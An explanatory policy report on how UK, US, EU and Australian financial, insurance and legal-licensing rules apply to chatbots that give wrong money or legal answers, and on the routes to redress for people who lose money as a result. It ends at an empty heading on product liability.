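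The scarcity of proven financial losses should be read with the same caution. Suppose that 10,000 people a year lose money because of a chatbot's wrong answer about tax, pensions or insurance, and that half of them find out. If 6% of those 5,000 seek redress, one in thirty of those seeking redress goes to court, and one in ten court cases ends in a published decision, there will be one published decision a year. The 6% is the share who sought redress among people who had noticed problems with AI in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's survey. The other figures are invented, but on such assumptions we could not tell from an almost empty record whether there were 1,000 losses a year or 10,000. A million losses a year, however, would produce about 100 decisions, enough for someone to have noticed.

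The lack of cases is some evidence against the highest estimates of financial harm, at least for losses that people can see and prove. It is stronger evidence about large losses than small ones, because someone who has lost £50,000 has good reason to consult a lawyer or contact a newspaper, while few people would do either over £80 of tax. Even for large losses, it may be too early to tell. A saver who took a chatbot's advice on a pension in 2025 might not discover the mistake until they retire, and by then they may no longer have a record of the conversation.

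## Financial and insurance regulation: present cover and proposed changes

Even if a saver discovers a chatbot's mistake in time and has kept the conversation, they still need somebody to complain to. In a review for the FCA published on 6 July 2026, Mills called for the regulator to re-examine within months how far its rules cover general-purpose chatbots. The FCA has since published examples of good practice and asked chatbot providers for disclaimers, but it does not plan extra rules for AI or intend to press for new laws.

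### One wrong pension answer from three suppliers

In an earlier example, a 58-year-old who had already drawn flexible income from a pension paid in £53,750 because a chatbot gave the general contribution limit of £60,000 instead of the correct £10,000. The tax charge was £17,500 and the lasting loss about £6,560.

If a general-purpose chatbot gave the answer, neither the ombudsman nor the FSCS can help, because the FCA does not regulate these chatbots. The saver has to rely on the chatbot company's goodwill or on the general law.

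A saver who got the same answer from a bank's chatbot would be much better placed. The bank must follow the Consumer Duty, which the FCA says requires its communications to meet customers' information needs. It could not blame the company that built the model, because the FCA holds firms responsible for AI services that third parties supply, as EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports. A senior manager may also have to answer for the failure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's briefing *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* expects responsibility for AI to fall broadly to the heads of operations or risk, but notes that the FCA has not settled the matter.

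The saver can complain to the bank and then to the ombudsman. The ombudsman can consider the complaint even though a tax limit is information rather than advice, because its remit covers what a firm tells customers in connection with its regulated business. If it upheld the complaint, it would normally try to put the saver in the position they would have been in without the mistake, so compensation would be closer to the lasting loss of £6,560 than to the £17,500 charge. If the bank collapsed, the FSCS would protect deposits up to its limit, but it probably would not cover a loss caused by a wrong tax figure.

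The third supplier is a specialised advice tool, which is likely to fall within the FCA's remit. An authorised firm whose tool recommends a pension contribution has to check that the contribution suits the customer, which should include asking whether they have already drawn income. If the firm doesn't ask, the saver can go to the ombudsman, or to the FSCS if the firm has gone out of business. A company that operates without the permission it needs commits an offence, and its customers cannot use either service.

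| Supplier of the answer | FCA | Ombudsman | FSCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbot | Outside its remit, in the FCA's view | No | No |
| Bank's chatbot | Yes, including the Consumer Duty | Yes, even for information | Only if the bank has failed, and probably not for a wrong tax figure |
| Authorised advice tool | Yes, including rules on suitability | Yes | Yes, if the firm has failed and gave regulated advice |
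| Advice tool that needs permission but lacks it | Can take enforcement action | No | No |

A customer can look up a firm's permissions on the FCA's public register, but an app's name may differ from that of the firm behind it.

### The tests that decide

The regulatory perimeter, which separates the activities the FCA supervises from those it does not, depends on what a business does. Mills observes that the FCA can regulate an activity whether the business is a bank, a technology company or even a dentist. A technology company that makes a chatbot can therefore fall within the perimeter if the chatbot's answers amount to a regulated activity.

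In DRCF's *FCA Authorisation and Data Protection Considerations for Firms using AI* (2025), the FCA explained the main test for investment advice to a company that makes AI software for financial advisers. Advice is regulated when someone gives it to an investor or potential investor and it concerns the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment.

The wrong pension answer, "You can pay in £60,000 this year", does not meet that test. It states a tax limit, not the merits of an investment, so a human could say it without the FCA's permission. "Put £53,750 into your personal pension before April" is much closer to regulated advice, because it recommends putting money into a particular pension. Even if the FCA decided that general-purpose chatbots can give investment advice, some of their most expensive mistakes would still not count as advice.

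Chatbot answers about debt can come closer to the boundary of regulated advice. Advising a borrower on how to pay off a particular debt is a separate regulated activity, and chatbots have told people to clear their most expensive debts first without accounting for whether they were behind on rent.

A **personal recommendation** is one that the adviser presents as suitable for the customer or bases on the customer's circumstances. For most authorised firms, investment advice is a regulated activity only if it includes a personal recommendation. This gives firms that the FCA already supervises more freedom to offer guidance. A business without authorisation faces a wider test, under which advice on a particular investment can be regulated even if it is not personal. A chatbot's maker could not use the narrower test just by showing that an answer was not personal, because it would also need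 to be authorised.

The FCA also has guidance on software that generates signals to buy, sell or hold particular investments. It generally treats these signals as advice from whoever is responsible for the software. The exception is when users must control the settings and inputs so fully that the signals are really their own, as when someone programs a trading tool to alert them if a share falls below £5. A chatbot user also supplies the inputs, but does not decide how the model weighs age, debts and appetite for risk. The exception therefore seems a poor fit for a chatbot that names a fund, though a court or the FCA could disagree.

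The activity must also take place **by way of business**, which Mills describes as acting continuously and for commercial purposes. A chatbot's maker probably has its best argument here. It sells general help with tasks such as writing and coding, and can argue that it is not in the business of advising on investments just because some users ask about them. The argument is weaker if the maker advertises its chatbot as a financial planner, or if banks pay the maker for customers the chatbot sends them.

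In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett describes putting requests for financial advice to several widely available models and argues that the FCA's conclusion deserves serious scrutiny. Such a test can show that a chatbot recommends particular investments, but not that its maker is in the business of recommending them.

The Mills Review calls such answers "advice-like support". Its glossary defines this as highly personalised support from advanced AI models that falls outside the regulatory perimeter but would be regulated advice if it fell inside. Under this definition, the content can be the same as a regulated adviser's, but the definition gives no reason why the law should treat the two differently.

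### Insurance, and policies sold inside chatbots

UK law has separate tests for insurance. It regulates advising on a particular policy, arranging it and helping a customer take it out, which are all forms of insurance distribution. A business needs permission to do any of these for remuneration, including commission. A business whose chatbot explains what an excess is, and which earns nothing from insurers, is well outside these rules. A business that earns commission when its chatbot helps a user choose and buy a travel policy is probably covered. A business can remain outside the rules if it only passes on general information or a customer's details and gives no further help towards a sale.

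A regulated seller must find out what the customer needs and offer only policies consistent with those needs, even if it does not give advice. If it recommends a policy, it must also take reasonable care that the recommendation is suitable. If the insurer fails, the FSCS pays 90% of most valid travel claims, but it does not cover any amount that the insurer properly deducted from a claim.

Companies have begun to offer insurance services in general-purpose chatbots. In February 2026, Insurify, a US comparison site, launched an app in ChatGPT that lets people compare car insurance prices. A conversation that uses such an app can mix information from a licensed seller with explanations from a model that no insurance regulator supervises.

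Suppose a UK broker sold travel insurance in this way. The traveller in the earlier example, who had treatment for a heart condition eighteen months ago, asks the chatbot what the broker's question about the past two years covers. The chatbot replies that insurers look back only 180 days, so the traveller answers "no" and later loses £4,000 of a £10,000 claim.

The broker asked a clear question, and the insurer was entitled to reduce the claim. A complaint to the ombudsman about either might therefore fail, and the ombudsman could not consider a complaint about the chatbot. The traveller's best argument might be that the Consumer Duty covers foreseeable harm, and that a broker that chooses to sell inside a chatbot can foresee customers asking the chatbot about the broker's questions. The broker could reduce the risk by moving medical questions to its own website, or by testing how the chatbot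 explains them.

### What the Mills Review proposed

Mills describes five roles that people can have as AI takes on more of a financial task.

| Person's role | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool |
| Collaborator | Plans and works with the person |
| Consultant | Compares options and recommends one, and the person decides |
| Approver | Prepares an action for the person to authorise |
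| Observer | Acts within agreed limits while the person monitors it |

According to Mills, the regulatory perimeter becomes harder to apply at the consultant stage, because personalised recommendations from outside it begin to resemble regulated advice. Consumers who ask a chatbot which pension to choose are already at that stage. The Consumer Duty becomes harder to apply only later, at the observer stage, when an AI system might make thousands of small decisions that the customer never sees.

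The review concluded that the regulatory framework is sound overall. Its seven recommendations cover the regulatory perimeter, coordination between authorities, rules for increasingly autonomous AI, the FCA's AI testing programme, infrastructure for AI agents, the FCA's own use of AI and a public-interest service for consumers. The proposals on the perimeter and the public-interest service matter most to someone who has received a wrong answer.

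Mills wanted the FCA to finish a review of the regulatory perimeter within three to six months, between 6 October 2026 and 6 January 2027. It would examine how people use general-purpose models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm might result. Lawyers would consider how the advice and by-way-of-business tests apply to a conversation, and when a chatbot might be arranging or promoting a financial product. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter or leave things as they are.

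Insurance is missing from that list. This is odd because insurance comparison already relies largely on commission, and Mills warns that referral fees, paid placement and preferential routing could become established outside the regulatory perimeter before oversight adapts.

Under the proposed graduated approach, the FCA would first monitor how far people rely on AI and whether it harms them, and talk to chatbot providers about their business models. If risks emerged, it could introduce rules for specific activities without requiring providers to become fully authorised firms. Mills wants the thresholds for action to depend on observed consumer harm, market distortion or unfair avoidance of regulation.

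That is sensible in principle, but the FCA might never reach its threshold if it waited for complaints, because the ombudsman's figures leave out those about general-purpose chatbots. The FCA would have to look for losses itself, for example by surveying people about what advice they followed and what it cost them, or by putting the same questions to chatbots every few months.

**Wider powers.** In the longer term, Mills suggests asking the government to strengthen the FCA's powers under three regimes:

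- The designated activities regime lets the Treasury select an activity and have the FCA set rules for those who carry it on, without full authorisation. Mills wants the FCA to have direct powers under it. A rule of this kind could, for example, make chatbots ask whether a saver has drawn flexible income before they quote a pension limit.
- Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can decide for itself that a business has broken consumer law, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Mills would give the FCA and other sector regulators direct powers too. These would probably work better against misleading marketing than against an isolated wrong answer.
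- The critical third parties regime covers suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Mills would extend it beyond such systemic risks. As it stands, it is aimed at problems such as an outage at a model provider that many banks use, rather than at bad pension advice.

These powers could make errors less common or lead to penalties for a provider that misled people, but none would by itself let the saver take a complaint to the ombudsman. A right to redress would need separate provision.

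**A public-interest AI service.** Mills also wants the FCA to explore a free AI service that offers reliable financial information, guidance and support. The FCA would bring together the Treasury, consumer groups, financial firms and the Money and Pensions Service, the public body that already provides free money guidance. The AI service might help people find debt advice, understand pensions, recognise scams and seek redress. It could connect existing services through one interface, or the partners could commission an outside company to build the service.

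The service could help people who can't afford the best commercial models, and it would not have to earn commission. But it would make mistakes, and Mills leaves the partners to decide who would fund it and who would be responsible for what. Someone who lost £6,560 because of a public chatbot might reasonably expect a clearer route to compensation than they would have against a private one. The service would do little for people who kept asking ChatGPT because it was already on their phone.

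### How the FCA responded

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, responded in a speech on 19 October 2026, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. She called on AI providers to explain the limits of their financial information and advice through "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). This was a request rather than an order, because the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, and it set no deadline. Experiments suggest that general warnings do little to stop people relying on wrong answers.

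Many people wrongly believe that they could go to the ombudsman after bad advice from a general-purpose chatbot. A disclaimer could still be useful for correcting that belief if it were worded "You can't take a complaint about this answer to the Financial Ombudsman Service" instead of "AI can make mistakes". The FCA could test whether people understand the more specific wording and whether they then check important answers elsewhere.

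On the same day, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision of firms and its AI testing programme. EconoTimes reports that the examples cover testing results for different groups of customers, assigning responsibility and preparing for disruption, and that they introduce no new requirements. Rusu criticised firms for building tools that meet no defined need, exclude vulnerable customers or have overstated capabilities. A bank that followed the examples might give fewer wrong answers, but the examples are for regulated firms and do not cover makers of general-purpose chatbots.

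Rusu also said that major incident reporting should cover significant AI failures and near misses. If a bank's chatbot gave 5,000 customers an old pension limit, such a report could alert the FCA before most of them had acted on it. She promised to work with industry, other regulators and leading AI companies on a framework for agents that act on a customer's behalf. On 24 November, the FCA issued a statement on its expectations for such agents. *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (O'Hanlon, 2026) describes the statement as a warning that firms must communicate transparently.

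EconoTimes reports that the FCA is incorporating six of the seven Mills recommendations into its existing work, but does not name the other one. The measures described in the article match the recommendations on AI agents, coordination and the rules for autonomous systems, but none resembles the free public service. That service would also depend most on outside money and partners, so it may be the one left out, though this is only an inference. The perimeter recommendation is another possibility.

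It is also unclear whether the perimeter review has begun. EconoTimes gives no start date and reports only one measure for general-purpose chatbots, the request for disclaimers. If the FCA is following Mills's timetable, it has until 6 January 2027 to finish the review.

The FCA has been clearer about legislation. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that on 22 October, three days after Rusu's speech, the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, ruled out advocating legal changes. This appears to set aside Mills's suggestion of asking for wider powers, at least for now, even if the FCA counts the rest of the perimeter recommendation among the six. It also makes the perimeter review less likely to recommend that the government move the boundary.

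### The argument over doing more

On 20 January 2026, before Mills reported, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough about AI in financial services, according to Addleshaw Goddard. It wanted guidance by the end of 2026 on how the Consumer Duty and the rules on senior managers apply to AI. It also set the Treasury an end-of-year deadline and pressed for tests of how the financial system would cope with AI-related shocks.

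The October examples provide some of the guidance that the committee wanted. But the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' rules apply to regulated firms, so guidance on them would not help a saver misled by a general-purpose chatbot. Addleshaw Goddard reported earlier in the year that the Treasury had not yet designated any critical third parties.

Parliament and the Treasury can change which financial activities are regulated. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, describes seven new regulated activities for cryptoassets under a February 2026 order and plans to bring "buy now, pay later" credit under FCA regulation. However, crypto exchanges and lenders are easier to define than the part of a general-purpose chatbot that deals with money.

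The case for restraint is partly that chatbots could give more people access to advice. Few people take regulated advice, and Mills reports that only 30% hold life or income protection insurance and that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. A chatbot that gets people to move some of that money could do a lot of good, even if it occasionally quotes an out-of-date rate. But in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, a financial technology company, argues that the advice gap will not close by "giving everyone a plausible-sounding chatbot", because good advice depends on understanding the client.

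The effect of stricter rules also depends on how providers respond. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their pensions. It gives 900 of them a right answer worth £200 each and 100 a wrong one that costs them £600 each, for a net gain of £120,000. A rule that turned half the wrong answers into right ones would raise the gain to £160,000. But if the provider refused pension questions because of the rule, and the users found no other help, the gain would be zero. On these figures, the rule is worthwhile on average only if the chance that the provider refuses is below 25%. A narrow duty to ask about earlier withdrawals is much less likely to prompt a refusal than full liability as a financial adviser.

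Supporters of the present approach also argue that its rules already adapt. The FCA prefers principles to detailed rules because the technology changes quickly. In International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*, the regulator's chair, Ashley Alder, calls that approach critical to keeping pace. The *Response to UK FCA Mills Review* (2026) from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, backs the use of existing frameworks but asks for a version of the Consumer Duty guidance tailored to AI. These arguments are convincing for a bank's chatbot, which the Consumer Duty already covers, but weaker for ChatGPT, to which the rules do not apply.

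Regulated firms complained to Mills that they cannot offer the personalised support that unregulated AI platforms provide. Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and advisers, wants a "level playing field" as the perimeter evolves. The government could create one by regulating chatbots more or by letting regulated firms do more. Mills is open to the second option if AI becomes more capable and makes fewer mistakes, and suggests that the FCA might then adjust targeted support so that firms can use AI on a more individual basis. This could be attractive for consumers because the extra help would come from firms that the ombudsman covers.

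### The United States

US rules also depend on who gives the advice and how they earn money from it. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 broadly defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. Advisers owe clients duties of care and loyalty, whether a person or software produces the recommendation. Publishers of genuine, impersonal investment commentary are exempt. A chatbot's answer is hardly impersonal if it takes account of the user's age, debts and savings, but the chatbot's maker can still argue that selling a general subscription does not make it an investment adviser.

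FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, oversees stockbrokers. In June 2024, it reminded firms that its rules are technology-neutral, so firms must supervise AI tools and the accuracy of the information customers get from them. Brokers must also act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. A customer who loses money on a bad recommendation can usually take the broker to arbitration. The US has no close equivalent of the FSCS for bad advice. Its investor protection fund replaces cash and securities missing from a failed broker but does not compensate people for unsuitable investments.

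The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made the clearest statement on banks' chatbots in its June 2023 report, *Chatbots in Consumer Finance*. The report estimated that about 37% of Americans used a bank's chatbot in 2022. It warned that banks could break the law if a chatbot gave inaccurate information or failed to recognise a customer's dispute. For instance, a customer who tells a chatbot about an unauthorised payment may have legal rights that the bank must respect even if the chatbot doesn't recognise the dispute.

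The report did not create new rules, and the bureau is now much weaker. The Trump administration has tried to dismiss most of its staff since February 2025, and Congress nearly halved the cap on its funding that July. The underlying consumer laws still apply, and state attorneys general can enforce some of them. The bureau's legal remit also includes some financial advice to individuals, so it can arguably act on general-purpose chatbots in a way the FCA cannot. It is unlikely to test this while it is short of staff and money.

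American states regulate insurance and generally require a licence to sell, solicit or negotiate it. An app in ChatGPT that provides quotes through a licensed agency fits this system fairly easily. How the rules apply is less clear if, before the user opens the app, the chatbot itself tells them to drop their flood cover. That advice could affect the purchase as much as anything the licensed agency says, even though the chatbot's maker might not be soliciting insurance in the legal sense.

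### The European Union

EU law defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about one or more transactions in financial instruments. A firm that gives such advice must assess whether it suits the client. In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority told investment firms that their management bodies remain responsible for decisions made with AI. It also wanted firms to control staff use of outside AI tools, including public chatbots that employees consult on their own initiative.

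The EU's Insurance Distribution Directive covers some of what chatbots might do. It treats a website or other medium that compares or ranks policies as an insurance distributor if the customer can use it to take out a contract, directly or indirectly. A chatbot that ranks five travel policies and links to a checkout could therefore come within the rules even if it never explicitly recommends one. Distributors must identify the customer's demands and needs and, if they recommend a policy, explain why it would meet them best.

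The AI Act has limited effect on wrong advice. In finance, its list of high-risk uses covers judging creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. The list does not include a chatbot that only misstates a pension limit or a travel insurer's medical rules. Since August 2026, chatbots have generally had to disclose that they are AI unless that is obvious. But disclosure does not make the answers accurate, and people in experiments followed wrong advice even when they knew it came from AI.

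### Australia

Australia defines financial advice more broadly than the UK, including a recommendation or opinion intended to influence someone's decision about a particular financial product or a class of products. Telling someone to hold shares rather than bonds can therefore be financial advice there, while the FCA would usually regard it as generic. Advice becomes personal if the provider has considered the customer's goals, finances or needs, or if a reasonable person might expect it to have done so. The second test could matter for chatbots, because a user who has just typed in their salary, age and debts could reasonably expect the answer to take those details into account, even if the model ignored them.

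The broader definition gives Australians little extra protection unless regulators apply it to general-purpose chatbots. A licensed firm that advises consumers must belong to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which can award compensation. If the firm fails to pay, a separate scheme may cover some losses from personal advice, up to A$150,000. But the authority can consider complaints only about its members, so an Australian misled by a chatbot whose maker has never joined has the same problem as the British saver.

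## Legal-services licensing and liability for wrong answers

Most US states allow only lawyers to give legal advice, so a company whose chatbot tells a tenant how to fight an eviction may be breaking the law even if the answer is right. General-purpose chatbots still give such advice every day. Enforcing the licensing rules would seldom compensate a user who got a wrong answer. That user would normally have to sue the provider, and each kind of claim has a weakness when the only loss is financial.

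### What US states prohibit

States differ widely in how they define legal practice, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025). Alaska's ban on unlicensed practice applies only to people who present themselves as attorneys and either represent someone in court or charge for advice or documents. Georgia lets only licensed attorneys provide legal services or advice, and its ban expressly covers companies. California's statute forbids unlicensed practice without defining it, so the courts decide what counts.

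Suppose a chatbot tells a debtor, "I'm not a lawyer, but you should file an answer by Friday and argue that the debt is too old." Its maker would probably be safe in Alaska, because nobody has claimed to be an attorney, but in Georgia the reply looks like legal advice from an unlicensed company.

Some unauthorised practice of law is a felony in New York, punishable by up to four years in prison, and Texas allows sentences of up to ten years. But prosecutions are rare, and many disputes begin with a complaint from a lawyer rather than a dissatisfied customer.

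Private lawsuits have achieved little so far. *Access to Justice, AI, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law* (Hickey, 2026) describes two against DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". A court dismissed an Illinois law firm's suit because the firm lacked standing, the legal right to bring it. A Californian customer, who said some of the documents he had paid for were unusable, settled for an undisclosed sum. The pending case Nippon Life v. OpenAI also includes a claim of unauthorised practice, but the plaintiff is the AI user's opponent.

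### Why the rules fit software badly

To get a licence to practise law, a person must study, pass an exam and prove good character. A company can't do any of this, and states generally forbid companies to employ lawyers to serve the public. Outside a few experiments, an AI company that wants to comply has no licence to apply for.

Software also makes it harder to separate legal information, which anyone may give, from legal advice. A book counts as information because every reader gets the same text. In 1967, New York's highest court allowed the sale of *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions whose sale the local lawyers' association had tried to stop. A chatbot may begin with the same general explanation as a book, but once a tenant types in the date of the landlord's notice and the rent owed, its next reply depends on those facts. A user's question can therefore turn information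 into advice without the company deciding to give it.

The bans also take no account of accuracy. A state that fully enforced its ban would remove correct advice as well as mistakes.

Two states have written exemptions for software. In Texas, selling legal software is not legal practice if the product clearly states that it is no substitute for an attorney's advice. In experiments, however, general warnings did little to protect users. North Carolina exempts websites that fill in legal documents using a customer's answers. A local attorney must review every template, the company must register with the state bar, and it may not disclaim liability or limit the damages a customer can recover.

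North Carolina's conditions are much better for a customer who receives a faulty document. But they would be hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because it writes new text for each user and has no fixed template for an attorney to review.

### Who benefits from the ban

Bednarz, Byram and colleagues (2026) say in *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* that the bans protect consumers from harm, shield lawyers from competition, and deter new services because companies can't tell what is legal.

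The bans prevent people from selling legal help without a lawyer's licence and insurance, so the consumer-protection argument for them is strongest where one mistake can end a claim. But if enforcement were mainly meant to protect consumers, more cases would probably start with consumers. The online document company LegalZoom accused North Carolina's state bar of illegally restricting competition, and the exemption for document software came from their settlement.

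The access argument depends on what happens to people who get no help. The National Center for State Courts reports that creditors can win by default as much as 95% of the time in debt-collection cases, usually because the debtor never responds. A debtor who would otherwise ignore the papers has little to lose from imperfect help with an answer form. The argument is weaker for someone who would have called a legal aid office, or whose filing would reveal something damaging.

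Opponents of the bans also argue that legal advice is speech, which the First Amendment protects. Upsolve, a non-profit, made this argument in New York, where it wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers to help people fill in a one-page answer to a debt claim. In 2022, a federal judge applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a restriction on speech, and temporarily stopped the state from enforcing its ban against the volunteers. In September 2025, an appeals court ruled that the ban was content-neutral and had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, an easier test.

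The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. That month, the lower court applied the easier test and held that the plaintiffs had no First Amendment right to give the advice, in a ruling quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Hickey reports that Upsolve plans to appeal again. If New York may stop trained volunteers from giving free advice about a one-page form, a company will find it hard to argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's personal advice on every area of law.

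Regulators can also choose not to enforce a ban. In September 2025, Colorado became the first state to adopt a general policy of not prosecuting certain unlicensed legal services. Bednarz and colleagues recommend such policies as a temporary measure, and suggest favouring tools built for a narrow legal task over general-purpose chatbots. These policies don't change the law or prevent private lawsuits, and the regulator can withdraw them. They could bring better tools to market, but they would give users no new way to recover losses.

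### New York's S7263 and similar bills

New York came close to considering a direct right to compensation. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), Gonzalez argued that people should be able to seek damages if a chatbot claims to be a lawyer, doctor or other licensed professional and its advice harms them. Her bill, S7263, originally covered much more than such false claims.

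The original text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have barred any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a human gave it. On 26 May 2026, the Senate replaced this with a ban on knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional, and removed the user's right to sue. Most press coverage describes the earlier version. The table compares both versions with a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Curbing Harmful AI Tools By Offering Transparency Act* (CHATBOT Act, 2026).

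| | S7263, original | S7263A, amended | CHATBOT Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would ban | Responses that would be unlicensed practice if a human gave them | Knowingly allowing a chatbot to impersonate a licensed professional | Implying that the chatbot has a licence and that a licensed human gave or checked the answer |
| Fields | Law, medicine, engineering and others | The same | Law, finance, insurance, accounting, tax, health and social care |
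| Who could sue | People seeking damages | The state attorney general | Injured people, states and the Federal Trade Commission |
| Money | Actual damages, plus legal costs for wilful breaches | Penalties of up to $15,000 a day | For injured people, their loss or up to $5,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Is an AI notice a defence? | No | No | The bill has no rule on this, but a notice would probably help the company |

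A tenant might lose an $800 deposit because a chatbot gave the wrong deadline. Under the original S7263, the tenant could have claimed the $800 by arguing that the chatbot gave legal advice. The amended bill would apply only if the chatbot had posed as a lawyer, for example by signing its reply "Maria Lopez, Attorney at Law". Even then, the company could owe $450,000 in penalties for a month of violations while the tenant received nothing, though a court could order other remedies.

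The amended bill treats companies as knowing that a chatbot cannot lawfully practise law, but the attorney general would presumably still have to prove that the company knew about the impersonation. A company would not be liable if a user deliberately got round its safeguards. Neither version covers accountants, financial advisers or insurance agents, so a wrong answer about a pension or a tax return would not be covered.

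Much of the criticism was about the bill's original wording. The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* supported the aim of preventing impersonation but opposed the bill because it could restrict legitimate uses of AI. A committee of the New York State Bar Association, in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), backed the bill but wanted legislators to proceed one profession at a time, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake. The amendment addresses the complaint about breadth, but as a result it does not cover ordinary wrong answers from a chatbot that discloses it is a chatbot.

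The bill has not become law. According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), it went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 and was still there in early September. The Assembly's matching bill had reached its last stage before a vote. If the bill does not pass before the legislative session ends this year, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

New York did enact a different chatbot bill, S9051B, on 28 October. The Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) describes it as restricting how companion chatbots behave towards children. It does not address legal or financial advice.

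Bills like the original S7263 have failed elsewhere. New Hampshire's SB640 would have stopped AI from providing services that require a professional licence, but would not have let users sue. The state's Senate passed it in March, but the House rejected it (New Hampshire General Court, *relative to the use of artificial intelligence to provide services*, 2026). The law firm Dechert (2026) reports that a Virginia committee shelved a bill that covered many professions and would have let users sue. Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee have instead restricted AI mental-health services. In March, the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, many of them about AI companions, children or mental health.

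The federal CHATBOT Act, introduced in March, would do more for people who lose money. It covers tax and insurance, and gives people five years to sue from when they discovered the violation or reasonably could have, which would help those who find a pension mistake late. But its ban applies only if the chatbot suggests that it has a licence and also falsely suggests that a licensed human gave or checked the answer. The ban would usually not cover a chatbot that plainly says it is an AI, even if its advice is confident and wrong, because the second condition would not be met.

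### England and Wales

In England and Wales, anyone can charge for most kinds of legal advice. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities for authorised people: appearing in court for someone, conducting litigation, preparing certain property documents, preparing probate papers, notarial work and administering oaths. Separate rules cover immigration advice, and pretending to be a solicitor is an offence.

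A chatbot can tell a tenant in Leeds how to challenge an eviction without its maker needing a licence. If the answer is wrong, the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about authorised lawyers and law firms, can't help. Although Georgia bans such advice and England allows it, a misled user would have much the same difficulty getting compensation in either place.

An AI company can choose to become a regulated law firm. In 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which supervises most law firms in England and Wales, approved Garfield.Law, the first firm to provide its legal services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its system needs the client's approval before each step and does not suggest case law, where models tend to invent citations. Named solicitors remain responsible for the work, and the firm must carry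 insurance.

This arrangement addresses several problems with general-purpose chatbots, because the task is narrow, someone is accountable, and there is money to pay a valid claim. However, Garfield is built for creditors. If cheap tools make it easier to bring debt claims before similar tools exist to defend against them, people who are sued and have no lawyer could end up worse off.

In an independent review of legal regulation, Stephen Mayson (2020) proposed that all providers of legal services, including legal technology, should register and give consumers access to an ombudsman, whether or not their services were reserved. This would close the gap for specialised legal tools, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can deny that it is in the business of giving legal advice. The same problem arises in financial regulation. Registration fees and compliance costs could also drive out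 charities and small services that currently help people for free.

### Suing for a negligent answer

Markovich (2025), in *Scaling Justice*, argues that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws provide strong safeguards against harm from AI. The earlier example of a saver who lost about £6,560 because a chatbot gave the wrong pension limit would be a good test of that claim.

The most natural claim is negligent misstatement. The saver would have to prove a duty of care, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss, as Jake Moffatt had to in his case against Air Canada. Moffatt's case was different, though, because the airline was telling its own customer about its own refund rules.

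The maker of a general-purpose chatbot would probably deny that it owed any duty of care. English courts usually ask whether the defendant took responsibility for the statement, knowing that the claimant was likely to rely on it for a particular purpose. *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963) established this kind of claim, but the bank in that case escaped liability for a careless credit reference because it had stated that it accepted no responsibility.

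A disclaimer does not always defeat a consumer's claim, however. In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1990), the House of Lords held a surveyor liable to the buyer of a modest house for overlooking a serious defect, despite a disclaimer. The surveyor knew that buyers of such houses normally relied on the valuation, and the Lords found it unreasonable to exclude liability. A saver could argue that AI companies know how many people rely on their chatbots for financial decisions. A company could reply that the surveyor was a professional whom the buyer had paid, through the lender, to value one particular house.

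American courts have similar doubts about holding a company liable for information it supplies to the general public. In *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987), an investor relied on an online news report that did not make clear that its prices were in Canadian dollars. A New York court dismissed his claim because he had no closer relationship with the company than any other subscriber. A chatbot user has a better argument, because the answer responds to their own age, income and question.

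Proving carelessness may be as hard as proving a duty. A wrong answer does not show that the company was negligent, because even the best models make mistakes. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case, a Georgia court held that a false statement from ChatGPT was not enough to show that OpenAI was negligent, and gave weight to the company's efforts to reduce errors and warn users. A claim would be stronger if the company knew that its chatbot kept giving an out-of-date pension limit and did nothing. Published tests of chatbots' answers could therefore help later claimants, by making it harder for a company to say that it did not know about an error.

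A court might find the saver's reliance on the chatbot unreasonable because they moved £53,750 without checking HMRC's website, despite a warning on the chatbot's page that it could make mistakes. To prove causation, the saver would also have to show that they would have paid in less if they had known the real limit.

### Product liability and purely financial loss

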